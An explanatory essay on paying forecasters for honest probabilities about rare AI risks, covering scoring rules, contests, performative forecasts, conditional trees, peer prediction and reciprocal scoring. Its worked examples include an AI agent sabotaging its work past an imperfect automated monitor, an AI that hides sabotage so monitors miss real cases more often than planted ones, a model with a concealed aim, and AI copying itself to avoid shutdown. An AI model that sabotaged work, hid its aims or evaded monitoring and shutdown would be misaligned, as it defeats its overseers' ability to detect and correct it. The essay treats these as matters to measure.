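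Paying in lottery tickets avoids the trade-off. Instead of $19 or $99, a forecaster who reports 10% receives a 19% or 99% chance of a fixed prize. Whatever her attitude to risk, she prefers a higher chance of the prize to a lower one, so her best report is the one with the highest expected score. In Hossain and Okui's 2013 version, called the binarized scoring rule, a computer draws a random number between 0 and 1, and she wins the prize if her squared error is below that number. In their experiments, reports were closer to the true probability than under ordinary Brier payments. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021), an earlier version of Tsakas's work, points out that even with lottery tickets, the prize must be worth the same to her whether or not the event happens.

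Explaining to people how the tickets work can make their reports less truthful. In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (2022), Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson told laboratory participants the probability that a computer would pick one of two urns, then asked them to report that probability, so an honest answer required no judgement. Some participants saw how each report affected their chance of winning, while others learned only that truthful reports gave them the best chance. Those who saw the details gave more false reports, and the errors moved towards 50%. In a further test, participants chose directly among the pairs of winning chances, and most did not pick the pair that is best in theory.

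This may be because a false report can look better than a truthful one. Someone who believes the probability is 10% and looks up her chances of winning finds that reporting 10% gives her a 19% chance if the event happens and a 99% chance if it does not. Reporting 20% gives her 36% and 96%. The second pair looks better because the smaller chance nearly doubles while the larger falls by only three points. Her overall chance of winning is 90% instead of 91%, but she has to do the multiplication to see that, and the loss is slight.

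Writing about a related family of payment schemes, Lehmann argues that incentives don't work if respondents don't understand how their answers lead to rewards. The urn experiment suggests that partly understanding the scheme can be worse than simply being assured that honesty is the best strategy. For an expert panel, the sensible compromise is probably to tell everyone that honesty maximises their chance of winning, and to give the formula to anyone who asks.

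### Prizes for the best few

Most public forecasting takes the form of a contest. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) explain in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* that one large prize attracts more attention than many small payments and is simpler to pay. But a contestant wants to finish first, and the report with the best expected score may not give her the best chance of doing so. In their example, one forecaster believes an event has an 80% chance of happening and another believes it has a 90% chance. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she instead reports more than 90%, she wins if the event happens, which she thinks has an 80% chance.

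Rare harms make this worse. Suppose ten forecasters all believe 1% and compete for one prize on one question. If all are honest, they tie and each has a 10% chance of winning. A forecaster who alone reports 0.9% wins outright 99% of the time, so forecasters keep undercutting one another until the reports reach zero. If 200 forecasters compete and all report zero, each has a 0.5% chance of the prize. A forecaster who reports a high number instead has a 1% chance, provided nobody else does the same, because they win if the harm occurs. The organiser therefore receives mostly zeros and a few very high estimates, even though every forecaster believes 1%.

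Contestants do choose forecasts to improve their rank. Witkowski and colleagues quote the winner of a 2017 college basketball prediction contest on Kaggle, a platform for data science competitions. He modelled both the games and his rivals' likely entries, then searched for the entry with the best chance of a top-five finish.

Sempere and Lawsen simulated the effect. They placed a perfect forecaster, who knew the true distribution behind every answer, among 30 players in a tournament of five questions about continuous quantities. She finished in the top three 13.5% of the time when honest, 16.2% when she distorted one answer and 17.3% when she distorted two. They also ran 10,000 tournaments with ten yes-or-no questions and 35 players. Skilled forecasters who took their forecast closest to 50% and moved it at random to 0% or 100% were the most likely to reach the top five. Honest skilled forecasters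 were the least likely, behind unskilled ones who got lucky.

The usual advice is to add questions, and in these simulations the gain from distorting a single answer shrank considerably after about ten. But Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024) prove in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* that more questions do not always restore honesty. They consider a forecaster who knows whether each event has a 10% or a 90% chance, while her rivals know nothing and report 50%. With 32 questions or more, she is more likely to win if she reports 30% and 70%, because she is far ahead and can give up some expected score to protect her lead. Her gain is tiny, since with 32 questions the honest report already wins about 99.9% of the time. The more practical worry is that she can misreport by 20 points without reducing her chance of winning.

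Contests also discourage people from sharing what they know. The organisers of a tournament about AI progress on the Metaculus forecasting platform, with $50,000 in prizes, had to require at least three comments from each participant after the first round. One top-ten forecaster told Sempere and Lawsen that they had commented less on Metaculus over time, after realising that it was better not to share. Forecasters also have a reason to skip hard questions if they can choose which to answer and are ranked by average score. A forecaster with an average squared error of 0.09 worsens that average, in expectation, by answering any question with a true probability between 10% and 90%, even if she knows that probability exactly.

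No contest that picks its winner by a fixed calculation can make honesty strictly best in every situation. Witkowski and colleagues prove this from the fact that such a contest has only finitely many possible results, while there are infinitely many possible reports. Their solution is to draw the winner by lottery. With n forecasters and scores Rᵢ between 0 and 1, forecaster i wins with probability

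1/n + (1/n)·(Rᵢ − the average score of the others)

The forecasters' chances of winning the prize add up to 1. A forecaster can't control the others' scores, so she maximises her chance of winning by maximising her own expected score. Suppose three forecasters report 10%, 20% and 50%, and the event doesn't happen. Their chances of winning are 37.8%, 36.3% and 25.8%.

The drawback is that the best forecaster usually loses. To improve her chances, the organiser can hold a separate lottery for each question and give the prize to whoever wins the most. If the questions are independent and there are enough of them, the most accurate forecaster almost certainly wins. Rare harms would require too many questions. If one forecaster correctly reports 0.1% every time and another reports 1%, their chances of winning each lottery under the Brier rule differ by 0.008 percentage points, and picking the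 better one with 95% confidence would take about 400 million questions. The logarithmic rule would need fewer, but this type of lottery requires scores with a lower limit. Questions about AI are also not independent, since faster progress would affect most of them. The organiser would then have to use the version that averages a forecaster's chances across questions, in which nobody's chance can exceed 2/n.

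### Forecasts that change the outcome

Unlike a forecast of rain, a forecast of an AI accident may affect the event, because the company may delay the release in response. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that McCarthy's 1956 paper explicitly assumed that the forecaster cannot influence the event. Most later work has made the same assumption without stating it.

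Suppose a company would face a 15% risk of an accident if its forecaster reported zero, and that for each percentage point she reports, it takes precautions that lower the risk by half a point. The risk after a report of q is then

f(q) = 0.15 − 0.5q

A report of 10% is accurate, because it leads to a risk of exactly 10%. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) call such a report a fixed point and use it as their standard of honesty. Under the dollar version of the Brier rule, the forecaster expects $91 if she reports 10%. If she reports 20%, the risk falls to 5% and she expects $93. Reporting 20% maximizes her expected payment, even though it is four times the resulting risk.

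She gains by making the outcome more predictable. An honest forecaster's expected score under the Brier rule is lowest when the risk is 50%, so she benefits from pushing the risk towards zero even if her report becomes somewhat less accurate. If an alarming estimate made accidents more likely, for instance by setting off a race between companies, she would understate the risk instead. With f(q) = 0.05 + 0.5q, the accurate report is again 10%, but her best report is zero, which lowers the risk to 5%.

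For a smooth rule, any best report between 0 and 1 satisfies

q − f(q) = f'(q)·G'(q)/G''(q)

Here f'(q) is the influence of the report on the risk, and G'(q) is the stake. The error grows with both and shrinks with the curvature. For the Brier rule, the right-hand side is f'(q)·(q − ½), so the error is the influence multiplied by the distance from 50%. Rare events are therefore among the worst cases. Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated forecasts over five outcomes with randomly chosen influence. Across 948 cases, the best report was off by an average of 0.10, measured as the straight-line distance between the reported and true lists of probabilities. Chan (2022) had already reached the same basic conclusion with a more specific model in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*.

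For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if the forecaster's influence has a known limit, some proper rule can make the error as small as the organiser likes. However, such a rule can make incentives very uneven, and might have to offer millions of dollars for accuracy near one probability and a few cents near another. For three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

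The formula also gives a simpler adjustment. The error is zero where the stake is zero, and the organiser can move that point by adding a payment that depends only on whether the event happens. Such payments did not affect honesty before, but they do here. If the organiser adds $80 to the dollar version of the Brier rule when the accident happens, a report of 10% pays $99 either way, and the forecaster's best report in the example above is exactly 10%. The organiser needs a rough idea of the answer beforehand, and has to explain why the company is paying a bonus for accidents. Without the bonus, a forecaster who reports 10% is paid $80 less if an accident happens. The company may prefer that if she can also help prevent one.

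Spreading the influence over many people also works. If the company in the example responds to the average of 30 forecasters' reports, each forecaster has a thirtieth of the influence. When they all choose their best reports, they report 10.4% and the risk is 9.8%. Oesterheld and colleagues show that prediction markets also end up near a fixed point when each trader has little weight.

The company often wants forecasts for several plans so that it can choose between them. Suppose it will adopt whichever of two plans has the higher reported chance of meeting a safety target, and will score the forecaster only on that plan. She believes the chances are 60% for the first and 5% for the second. If she reports honestly, the company adopts the first and she expects $76. If she reports 4% for the first and an honest 5% for the second, the company adopts the second and she expects about $95. Her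 false forecast is never checked against an outcome because the company doesn't adopt the first plan.

Researchers study this problem as decision markets. According to Oesterheld and colleagues, Chen and co-authors proposed in 2014 that the decision-maker should choose partly at random. In the example, the company would adopt the plan with the lower reported chance 1% of the time and, when it does, multiply the forecaster's score by 100, with a small matching correction for the other plan. Each forecast then counts equally in her expected payment, whichever plan she recommends, so lying about the first plan costs her an expected $31 and gains her nothing. But the company must be willing to adopt the worse plan one time in a hundred. It might accept that when choosing between two ways of testing a model, but is unlikely to when deciding whether to release a model it thinks is dangerous.

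## Replacing an unanswerable question with ones that resolve

Every payment in the previous section depended on an outcome that somebody eventually observes. When the question is about a catastrophe by 2100, the organiser can look for events in the next few years that would change a forecaster's estimate, and ask about those. The organiser can then pay her for accuracy on part of her answer, and also learns what evidence would change her mind.

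### Splitting a distant question

The organiser starts by asking for the probability of the catastrophe, u. The forecaster then picks an indicator, which is an event that will or won't have happened by a date such as 2030. She gives the probability c of the indicator, and the probability u₁ of the catastrophe if the indicator happens. Her probability u₀ of the catastrophe if the indicator doesn't happen follows from these, because the parts have to add up:

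u = c·u₁ + (1 − c)·u₀

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) gives the example of Alice, who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030, and if it does, she will raise her estimate to 28%. That possibility contributes 0.35 × 28%, or 9.8 percentage points, to her total. The other 10.2 points must come from the 65% of cases in which AI does not do this, so her estimate in those cases has to be 15.7%. If she had said 60% instead of 28%, the first possibility alone would have contributed 21 points, more than her total, and the organiser should have asked her to revise at least one of her estimates.

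Alice expects her estimate to move from 20% to either 28% or 15.7%, although the probability-weighted average of the two is still 20%. The organiser can use the size of the expected move to measure how informative the indicator is. If Alice still reported 20% after learning the answer, her regret under the logarithmic rule would be 0.0184 if the indicator had happened and 0.0062 if it hadn't. Weighting these by 35% and 65% gives 0.0104, which is how much learning the answer would add to her expected score. Learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would add 0.500, so the indicator provides 2.1% of the most she could learn.

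An indicator scores well on this measure only if it is reasonably likely to happen and would change the estimate. An event that would raise Alice's estimate to 90% but has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening would score about 0.2% of the maximum.

A scoring rule can reward only part of Alice's answer. In 2030, the organiser can pay her for the 35% under any strictly proper rule, but the 28% and the 15.7% can't be scored by then. If she doubled both, her total would be 40% and her answers would still be consistent with each other. The organiser can ask her again in 2030 and see whether she moves to the number she announced, but that would test only how well she predicted her own reaction.

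### Conditional trees

McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, based an interview method on this arithmetic. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters for about an hour each. They asked each person for events that had at least a 10% chance and would change that person's estimate of the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100. Most interviews followed a path of increasing risk across three dates, with each event conditional on the one before.

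A team of writers then turned the events into 75 questions with exact criteria. One question resolves "yes" if, by 2030, AI systems in some country freeze assets affecting at least 1% of the population for over a year, keep at least 5% of voting-age citizens out of a national election, or meet one of several similar conditions. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each question, and the researchers put 13 questions into a longer survey that allowed about 20 minutes per question. The survey software checked whether c·u₁ exceeded u and, if it did, prompted the respondent to revise.

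Among questions resolving by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative to the superforecasters as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. But even the best of them, about frozen assets and elections, provided only 3.6% of the maximum on average, and most of that came from one person. This person gave the event a 0.5% chance, but would raise their estimate of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. Half of their estimated risk therefore came from scenarios in which the event happens, and the question provided 25% of the maximum for them. Three of the others would not have changed their estimate at all. With so few respondents, none of the differences between the questions in the survey was statistically significant.

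Splitting the question may also change the answer. Seven of the superforecasters later gave probabilities for all 16 combinations of four indicators, on a form that showed them the total risk their answers implied. Two had roughly quadrupled their estimates since the first survey, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that events in the intervening months or the exercise itself could explain the increases. If it was the exercise, the original estimates were less settled than we assume when we use a scoring rule.

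### What would change each side's mind

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute used indicators to study a disagreement about the risk of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. It recruited 11 AI experts who were concerned about the risk and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. They spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing, with a median of 31 hours for the concerned group and 80 for the sceptics. The concerned group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

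The participants proposed events that could settle the argument by 2030. The table gives each group's median answers for five of the strongest.

| Indicator by 2030 | Concerned: chance | Concerned: risk if it happens / if not | Sceptics: chance | Sceptics: risk if it happens / if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate itself and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% | 1% / 0.1% |
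| Respected alignment researchers change their minds about the risk | 20% | 6% / 32.4% | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| Major powers go to war | 11.5% | 40% / 18.9% | 2% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
| Superforecasters change their minds about the risk | 30% | 28% / 16.7% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Technologies capable of causing extinction are expected | 40% | 25% / 25% | 20% | 0.75% / 0.19% |

(Each number is a separate median, so the rows need not add up as one person's answers must.)

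The concerned group mostly wanted evidence about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments and wanted evidence of lethal technologies or of AI seeking power. Both groups also expected to learn a lot from whether their own peers changed their minds. This makes sense if peers would change their minds only in response to new evidence, but it gives an organiser little idea of what that evidence would be.

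The evaluators' finding in the first row was among the strongest indicators for both groups. For a typical pair of opponents, Rosenberg and colleagues expect resolving it to narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. The table shows why the effect is so small. If a sceptic accepted the concerned group's 25% chance of such a finding but kept the sceptics' estimates of what it would mean, their estimate of total risk would be 0.25 × 1% + 0.75 × 0.1%, or about 0.3%, which is a sixtieth of 20%.

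*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes two imaginary people who put the risk of extinction at 1% and 40%. Both consider extinction about 90% likely if AI transforms economic growth by 2030, and very unlikely if it does not. They differ only on the chance of such growth, which one puts at 1% and the other at 44%. A scoring rule would suit that disagreement, because it could reward whoever was right about growth. In the real collaboration, participants disagreed mostly about the conditional estimates, which no one can score by 2030.

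The Forecasting Research Institute notes that if a single question could greatly reduce the disagreement in expectation, the two sides would probably disagree less already. Several indicators together might do better, but their effects can't be added up because the study collected no estimates of how they were correlated. Much of the dispute concerns events after 2030. Both groups gave powerful AI close to a 90% chance of arriving by 2100, but their median dates for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future were 2045 and 2450.

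### Conditional estimates are not causal effects

The median LEAP expert puts the risk for 2050 at 1% if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. A policymaker might conclude that slowing AI down would cut the risk by four-fifths.

But the two numbers apply to worlds that would differ in more than the speed of AI. Suppose the risk depends only on whether governments are racing each other to build AI, and that a race has an even chance of happening. Progress is rapid nine times in ten with a race and slow nine times in ten without one. If the risk by 2050 is 5.5% with a race and 0.5% without, it is 5% given rapid progress and 1% given slow progress. Yet slowing progress while the race continued would leave the risk at 5.5%.

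The LEAP experts seem to believe that faster AI progress would itself raise the risk to some extent. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, both optimists and pessimists wrote that it would do so by giving society less time to adapt. The institute says only that the scenarios allow it to "partially identify" the additional risk, which is a fair description.

A conditional estimate can even move in the opposite direction from the event's effect on the risk. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that if the United States passes strict AI laws by 2030, the laws may reduce the risk, but their passage could also be a sign that AI has become alarming. A forecaster might therefore raise her estimate on hearing of laws she supports. The collaboration's questions didn't say whether participants should hold everything else equal, and most seem to have taken into account whatever the event would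 reveal about the world.

An organiser who wants the causal effect should ask for it directly, for example with the question of how the risk would change if a treaty slowed AI for reasons unrelated to AI's dangers. Scoring the answers against outcomes would require someone to set the speed of AI at random, just as the company in the previous section sometimes chose its plans at random.

### When the indicator makes mistakes

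So far the organiser has observed the indicator correctly. Many practical indicators make mistakes. Suppose a company wants the probability that an AI agent sabotages its work in a given session. An automated monitor raises an alarm in a fraction a of the harmless sessions and misses a fraction m of the sabotage. If the company pays on the alarm as though it were the truth, a forecaster who believes p does best to report her expectation of the alarm, as with any proxy:

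(1 − m)·p + a·(1 − p) = a + (1 − a − m)·p

With p at 0.1%, a at 1% and m at 20%, she reports 1.08%. Real sabotage contributes only 0.08 percentage points of this, and false alarms contribute the rest. If her belief rose tenfold, to 1%, her report would rise only to 1.79%.

Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, remove this bias. Write z for the indicator, which is 1 if there is an alarm and 0 if there isn't. Instead of paying on z, the company pays on

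(z − a) / (1 − a − m)

If there was sabotage, z is 1 − m on average, so the corrected number averages (1 − m − a)/(1 − a − m), which is 1. If there was none, z averages a, so the corrected number averages 0. It therefore has the same expected value as the true outcome, and honesty is again the best choice. The same correction works for any proper rule. The payment after an alarm becomes

[(1 − a)·S(q, 1) − m·S(q, 0)] / (1 − a − m)

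and the payment without one becomes

[(1 − m)·S(q, 0) − a·S(q, 1)] / (1 − a − m)

In the dollar version of the Brier rule, a forecaster who reports 0.1% receives $101.26 if there is no alarm and owes $25.07 if there is. Her expected payment is $99.90, the same as if the company could observe the true outcome. A company that can't collect money from forecasters would have to add about $25 to every payment.

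The correction also makes her income less predictable. If w is the probability of an alarm and x her stake, the variance of her payment is

x²·w(1 − w) / (1 − a − m)²

This variance is 17 times that of a payment based on the truth when the belief is 0.1%. The standard deviation rises from about $3 to $13, while the expected loss from reporting 1% instead of 0.1% remains less than a cent. The variance would rise by only about half at a belief of 50%. As a + m approaches 1, the variance becomes infinite because the alarm carries no information about sabotage.

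The correction also depends on knowing the monitor's error rates. Suppose the company uses a false-alarm rate of 1% in the formula, but the forecaster correctly believes the rate is 1.5%. Her best report is then 0.73%, seven times her belief. If she thinks the rate is 0.5%, her best report is zero. An error in the miss rate matters much less. If the formula assumes that the monitor misses 20% of sabotage and she correctly believes it misses 30%, she reports 0.087%. The company would have to run the monitor on some 15,000 sessions known to be harmless to estimate the false-alarm rate with a standard error of 0.08 percentage points. An error of that size would still shift reports by about 0.1 points.

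When nobody knows the error rates, Liu and Chen estimate them from agreement among several reports. With three similar monitors, the company would count how often one raises an alarm, how often a pair does and how often all three do. This gives three equations for three unknowns: the false-alarm rate, the miss rate and the true frequency of sabotage. The equations have a second solution with "sabotage" and "harmless" swapped, so the company must also know whether sabotage occurs in more or less than half of sessions, which is easy to tell when the harm is rare.

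It is harder to ensure that the monitors make mistakes independently. If one harmless session in a thousand sets off all three for a shared reason, such as a security drill, the method counts those sessions as sabotage and nearly doubles its estimate of how often sabotage occurs.

Some evidence suggests that this kind of correction is useful in practice. Wang, Liu and Chen (2019), in *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction*, used it as one of five ways to pick out good forecasters without knowing any outcomes. On 14 sets of human forecasts, all five improved on standard ways of combining answers. However, ranking forecasters is much easier than recovering a probability of 0.1%.

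### Investigating some of the cases

A company can also pay people to find out what happened. If a full investigation of each session costs too much, it can investigate a random 5% and pay forecasters only on those. Honesty remains the best choice if neither the report nor the outcome affects the chance of payment. However, the incentive to be honest falls to a twentieth unless the company multiplies each payment by 20.

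Companies are likely to investigate the sessions that worry them most, and this can destroy the incentive to report honestly. Suppose the company investigates whenever a forecaster reports 5% or more, and pays her by the Brier rule if it investigates and a flat fee if it doesn't. No flat fee will keep every forecaster honest. Someone who is sure the session is harmless would receive $99.75 for reporting 5%, so the fee must be at least that much to keep her from exaggerating. But someone who believes the risk is 10% expects only $91 from an honest report, so she will report less than 5% and take the fee.

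*Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about people who report their own competence when only some of them are tested. Applying a proper scoring rule only to those tested does not make people report truthfully. Fining anyone whose test result falls short of their claim also fails if the tests are noisy, because some honest people would be fined.

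The company can use the same solution as for choosing between plans in the previous section, which is to give every report a known chance of investigation and divide the score by that chance. It could investigate half of the sessions with high reports and 2% of the rest, multiplying payments by 2 in the first group and by 50 in the second. Every forecaster then has the same expected payment as if the company investigated every session, though a low report will usually earn nothing and occasionally earn about $5,000.

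Purely random investigations find few cases of rare harms. Among 10,000 sessions with a sabotage rate of 0.1%, a 5% sample would contain half a case on average. The monitor would raise about 108 alarms, eight of them real. Investigating every alarm would therefore take about a fifth as much work as the random sample and find 16 times as many cases. It would also eliminate the false alarms, provided the investigators can recognise them.

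If the company then pays on confirmed alarms, the forecaster's expectation is (1 − m)·p, or 0.08%. Dividing the confirmed outcome by 0.8 restores the correct 0.1%. The company still needs to know the miss rate, but a moderate error in that rate changes the report only in proportion. The company can estimate the rate by planting 100 sessions with known sabotage and counting how many the monitor catches. If the monitor catches 80, the standard error is four percentage points, and an error of that size would shift the forecaster's report by about a twentieth of its value.

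The planted cases have to resemble the real ones, though. If an AI system that is capable of sabotage is also good at hiding it, the monitor will miss a larger share of real cases than of planted ones, and the investigators may too.

### Leaving the verdict to a later panel

When no investigation could settle a question, the organiser can promise to ask a panel of experts later. Several of the conditional-tree questions work this way, including one that resolves "yes" if a panel believes that pathogens capable of causing extinction are possible and will soon be practical at fairly low cost. The panel will know more than today's forecasters, and it can judge matters that leave no clear record.

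The verdict is still a proxy, so the best report depends on who sits on the panel. Suppose the organiser will pay Alice in 2030 according to the panel's estimate that year of the risk of catastrophe by 2100. If the panel members reason exactly as she does, they will say 28% or 15.7%, depending on whether AI has avoided shutdown. She expects 20% on average, so her honest estimate of 20% is her best report. If the panel members are typical sceptics from the 2023 collaboration, they will say 1% or 0.1%, assuming her indicator is equivalent to the evaluators' finding. Her best report is then the average she expects from them, about 0.4%. The choice of panel therefore changes her best report almost fiftyfold, even though her own beliefs are the same in both cases.

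LEAP asked a broader question that a later panel will resolve. Forecasters predicted what percentage of LEAP panellists would say, at the end of 2030, that AI progress had best matched a slow, moderate or rapid scenario. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* at first presented the results as probabilities of the scenarios. Critics objected that forecasters had predicted shares of a vote. The institute corrected the text to say that the average expert thinks "23% of LEAP panelists will say" that progress has been rapid.

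The difference matters because the same 23% can express different beliefs. One forecaster may be certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid". Another may think there is a 23% chance that everyone chooses it and a 77% chance that no one does. Under squared error, both should answer 23%, because that is the share each expects. Yet the first forecaster rules out a majority for "rapid", while the second gives it a 23% chance.

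The question itself is reasonable, since a vote in 2030 will give the institute something to score and "rapid progress" has no agreed measure. The expected share, 23%, is also the probability that a panellist drawn at random in 2030 will choose "rapid". But it should not replace the probability of rapid progress in the adding-up formula. The 5% risk under rapid progress assumes a world that fits the rapid scenario, while some of the votes behind the 23% may come from a world in which the panel can't agree on what happened. Multiplying the two gives 1.15 percentage points of the median expert's overall 2% for 2050, which looks plausible but may not be the contribution from rapid progress.

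## Scoring forecasters against one another

If a panel will settle a question by voting in 2030, forecasters must wait four years to be paid. An organiser who wants to pay them this month can use another forecaster's answer to the same question as the proxy outcome. As with any proxy, a forecaster then does best to report what she expects the other answer to be, which may be far from what she believes.

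Suppose two engineers, Ruth and Omar, test the same AI model for a concealed aim that nobody can ever confirm. Both start with a 10% probability that the aim exists. Their tests are independent, and each test raises an alarm 80% of the time if the aim exists and 10% if it does not. An alarm raises an engineer's probability to 47%, and a clean result lowers it to 2.4%. Neither sees the other's result. The organiser pays each of them $100 × (1 − d²), where d is the difference between their reported probabilities.

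### The pull towards what everyone knows

If Ruth's test raises an alarm, her own estimate is 47%, and she thinks there is a 43% chance that Omar's test raised one too. If Omar is honest, he will report 47% after an alarm or 2.4% after a clean result, so Ruth expects his report to average 22%, which makes 22% her best report. Omar can reason the same way. If he reports 22% after an alarm and 8% after a clean result, Ruth's best report falls to 14%. Another round of this reasoning lowers it to 11%, and further rounds bring it closer to 10%, the estimate they shared before running any tests.

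The reasoning stops only when Ruth and Omar each give the same report whatever their test shows. The chance of an alarm in Omar's test is 12% if Ruth's result is clean and 43% if hers is an alarm, a difference of 31 points. The gap between her best reports after an alarm and after a clean result is therefore 31% of the gap between his. His gap must likewise be 31% of hers, so both gaps must be zero.

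Ruth and Omar can each receive the full $100 by both reporting the same number, such as zero, whatever their tests show. If both are honest, they average $96, because their results sometimes differ. Both reporting zero is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither can gain by changing only their own report, but honest reporting is not an equilibrium here.

Lehmann reviews more than 25 schemes for paying people without checking their answers, and illustrates the problem using the example of two players who earn a reward if they give a photograph of a lynx the same label. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx does better to write only "lynx" if they doubt that the other player will recognise the species. Waggoner and Chen proved in 2014 that a scheme like this can elicit at most common knowledge. This is a serious limitation for AI risk, since organisers often consult company staff precisely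 because they know things that outsiders don't.

### Peer prediction

*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) proposed asking people for their evidence and letting the organiser do the forecasting. Ruth reports only "alarm" or "clean". The organiser then calculates the chance that Omar's result is an alarm, which is 43% if Ruth says "alarm" and 12% if she says "clean". A proper rule scores that probability against what Omar reports.

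If Ruth's test raised an alarm and Omar is honest, she enters the forecast she believes by saying "alarm". If she says "clean", she enters 12% instead of 43%, with a regret of $9.77 under the dollar version of the Brier rule. Honesty is therefore a strict equilibrium. The organiser can combine the two results to estimate the probability that the aim exists, so neither engineer has to state a probability.

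This requires Ruth and Omar to share a starting estimate, and the organiser to know both that estimate and how often the tests err. Suppose Ruth privately started at 1% instead of 10%. After an alarm, her estimate rises to 7.5%, and she gives Omar a 15% chance of an alarm. That is much closer to the 12% the organiser uses for a "clean" report than to the 43% for an alarm, so she expects to earn $7.55 more by reporting "clean". In this example, a tenfold difference in starting estimates is enough to make an engineer hide an alarm, and experts on AI risk often differ by more than that before they look at any new evidence.

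The scheme also leaves an incentive for uninformed agreement. If both engineers always say "clean", each earns $98.63, compared with an average of $87.27 for honesty. When a harm is rare, the organiser already expects a clean result, so people who agree to always report "clean" look like excellent forecasters.

### The Bayesian truth serum

Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, removed the need for the organiser to know the starting estimate. Each respondent chooses an answer from a list and also predicts what share of the others will choose each answer. Someone who chose answer k receives

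ln(x̄ₖ / ȳₖ) + α·Σⱼ x̄ⱼ·ln(yⱼ / x̄ⱼ)

Here x̄ⱼ is the share of respondents who chose answer j, yⱼ is the share predicted by the respondent being scored, ȳₖ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions for her answer, k, and α is a positive weight set by the organiser. The first term rewards her for choosing an answer that is more common than people predicted. The second term is a logarithmic score for her prediction, which is zero if she gets the shares exactly right and negative otherwise.

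Suppose several hundred engineers run independent tests on the model. Those who get an alarm predict that 43% of the others will too, and those with a clean result predict 12%. If the aim exists, 80% get an alarm and the geometric mean of the predictions is 33%, so "alarm" scores ln(80/33), or 0.88, on the first term. If the aim does not exist, 10% get an alarm against a predicted 13%, and "alarm" scores −0.29. An engineer whose test raised an alarm thinks there is a 47% chance that the aim exists, so she expects a score of 0.26 from saying "alarm" and −0.50 from saying "clean". An engineer with a clean result expects 0.03 from saying "clean" and −0.26 from saying "alarm".

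Honest answers have a higher expected score because people treat their own result as evidence about everyone else's. An engineer who saw an alarm expects alarms to be more common than her average colleague predicts, even if she still expects them to be a minority.

The organiser no longer has to know the starting estimate, but the respondents must still share one, and those who saw the same result must draw the same conclusions from it. The original version also needs a large group, though Lehmann lists later versions that work with two or three people. Other equilibria remain. If everyone swaps "alarm" and "clean" in both of their answers, all the shares swap too and nobody's score changes.

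Having to choose from a list of answers is a further limitation for anyone who wants a probability. An organiser could offer ranges, such as 0.1% to 1%, but the scores may not make sense as a measure of accuracy. Lehmann cites a 2019 study in which experts chose among seven ranges for future energy prices. For oil in Australia, the formula gave high scores to a rise of 11–25% and to a rise above 50%, but a negative score to anything in between.

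Researchers rarely explain the formula to respondents. Instead they say that truthful answers earn the highest scores, which Lehmann calls the "intimidation method". This seems to work. In an experiment by Weaver and Prelec, people asked hypothetically said they would donate 77% of their earnings, while people who really had to pay gave 44%. A third group, also asked hypothetically but told that honesty would raise their score, said 47%. An earlier section suggested giving forecasters a similar assurance under a proper scoring rule, where it is true whatever other people do. When forecasters are scored against one another, it is true only if the others are honest and the assumptions hold, so an organiser who gives it may be deceiving the panel.

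### Using many similar questions

If each person answers many questions of the same kind, the organiser can avoid paying for agreement that carries no information. Suppose Ruth and Omar each test the same 100 models. The organiser pays Ruth $1 if her answer on a model matches Omar's answer on the same model, and takes back $1 if it matches his answer on a different model, drawn at random. If both always say "clean", their answers match in both comparisons and Ruth earns nothing. If both are honest, their answers match 81% of the time on the same model and 72% of the time on different ones, so Ruth earns an average of 9 cents per model.

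Dasgupta and Ghosh developed a scheme of this type in 2013 for yes-or-no answers, and later researchers extended it to longer lists. The correction for faulty monitors in the previous section also relies on repeated questions. These methods assume that the questions are alike, that their outcomes are independent, and that only the truth makes the answers agree. The last assumption can easily fail. Suppose half of the models come from one developer, and both engineers report "alarm" for exactly those. They always match on the same model and match half the time on different ones, so they earn 50 cents per model without testing anything.

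The number of questions required can also be a problem. Lehmann describes a family of schemes with particularly strong guarantees that need more than twice as many questions as there are possible answers, so a choice among ten probability ranges would take over 20 questions per person. A company that audits thousands of sessions for sabotage has enough similar questions, but someone who asks about human extinction by 2100 has only one, since versions with different dates would not be independent.

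### Reciprocal scoring

In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) return to paying forecasters for being close to other forecasters, but choose the reference forecasters carefully. They recruit people with strong records, divide them into separate groups, and pay each person according to how close her forecast is to the other group's median. The Forecasting Research Institute used this method for long-range questions in its 2022 tournament.

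Karger and colleagues accept that forecasters could agree on several different answers. In their example, three forecasters estimate deaths from pandemics over the next century and win a prize only if all three give the same number. They could settle on zero without any effort, on 100 million after a quick search, or on 500 million after serious modelling. Only 500 million remains an equilibrium if everyone knows that at least one of them will always do the modelling, even without knowing which one, and expects careful work to lead to the same number.

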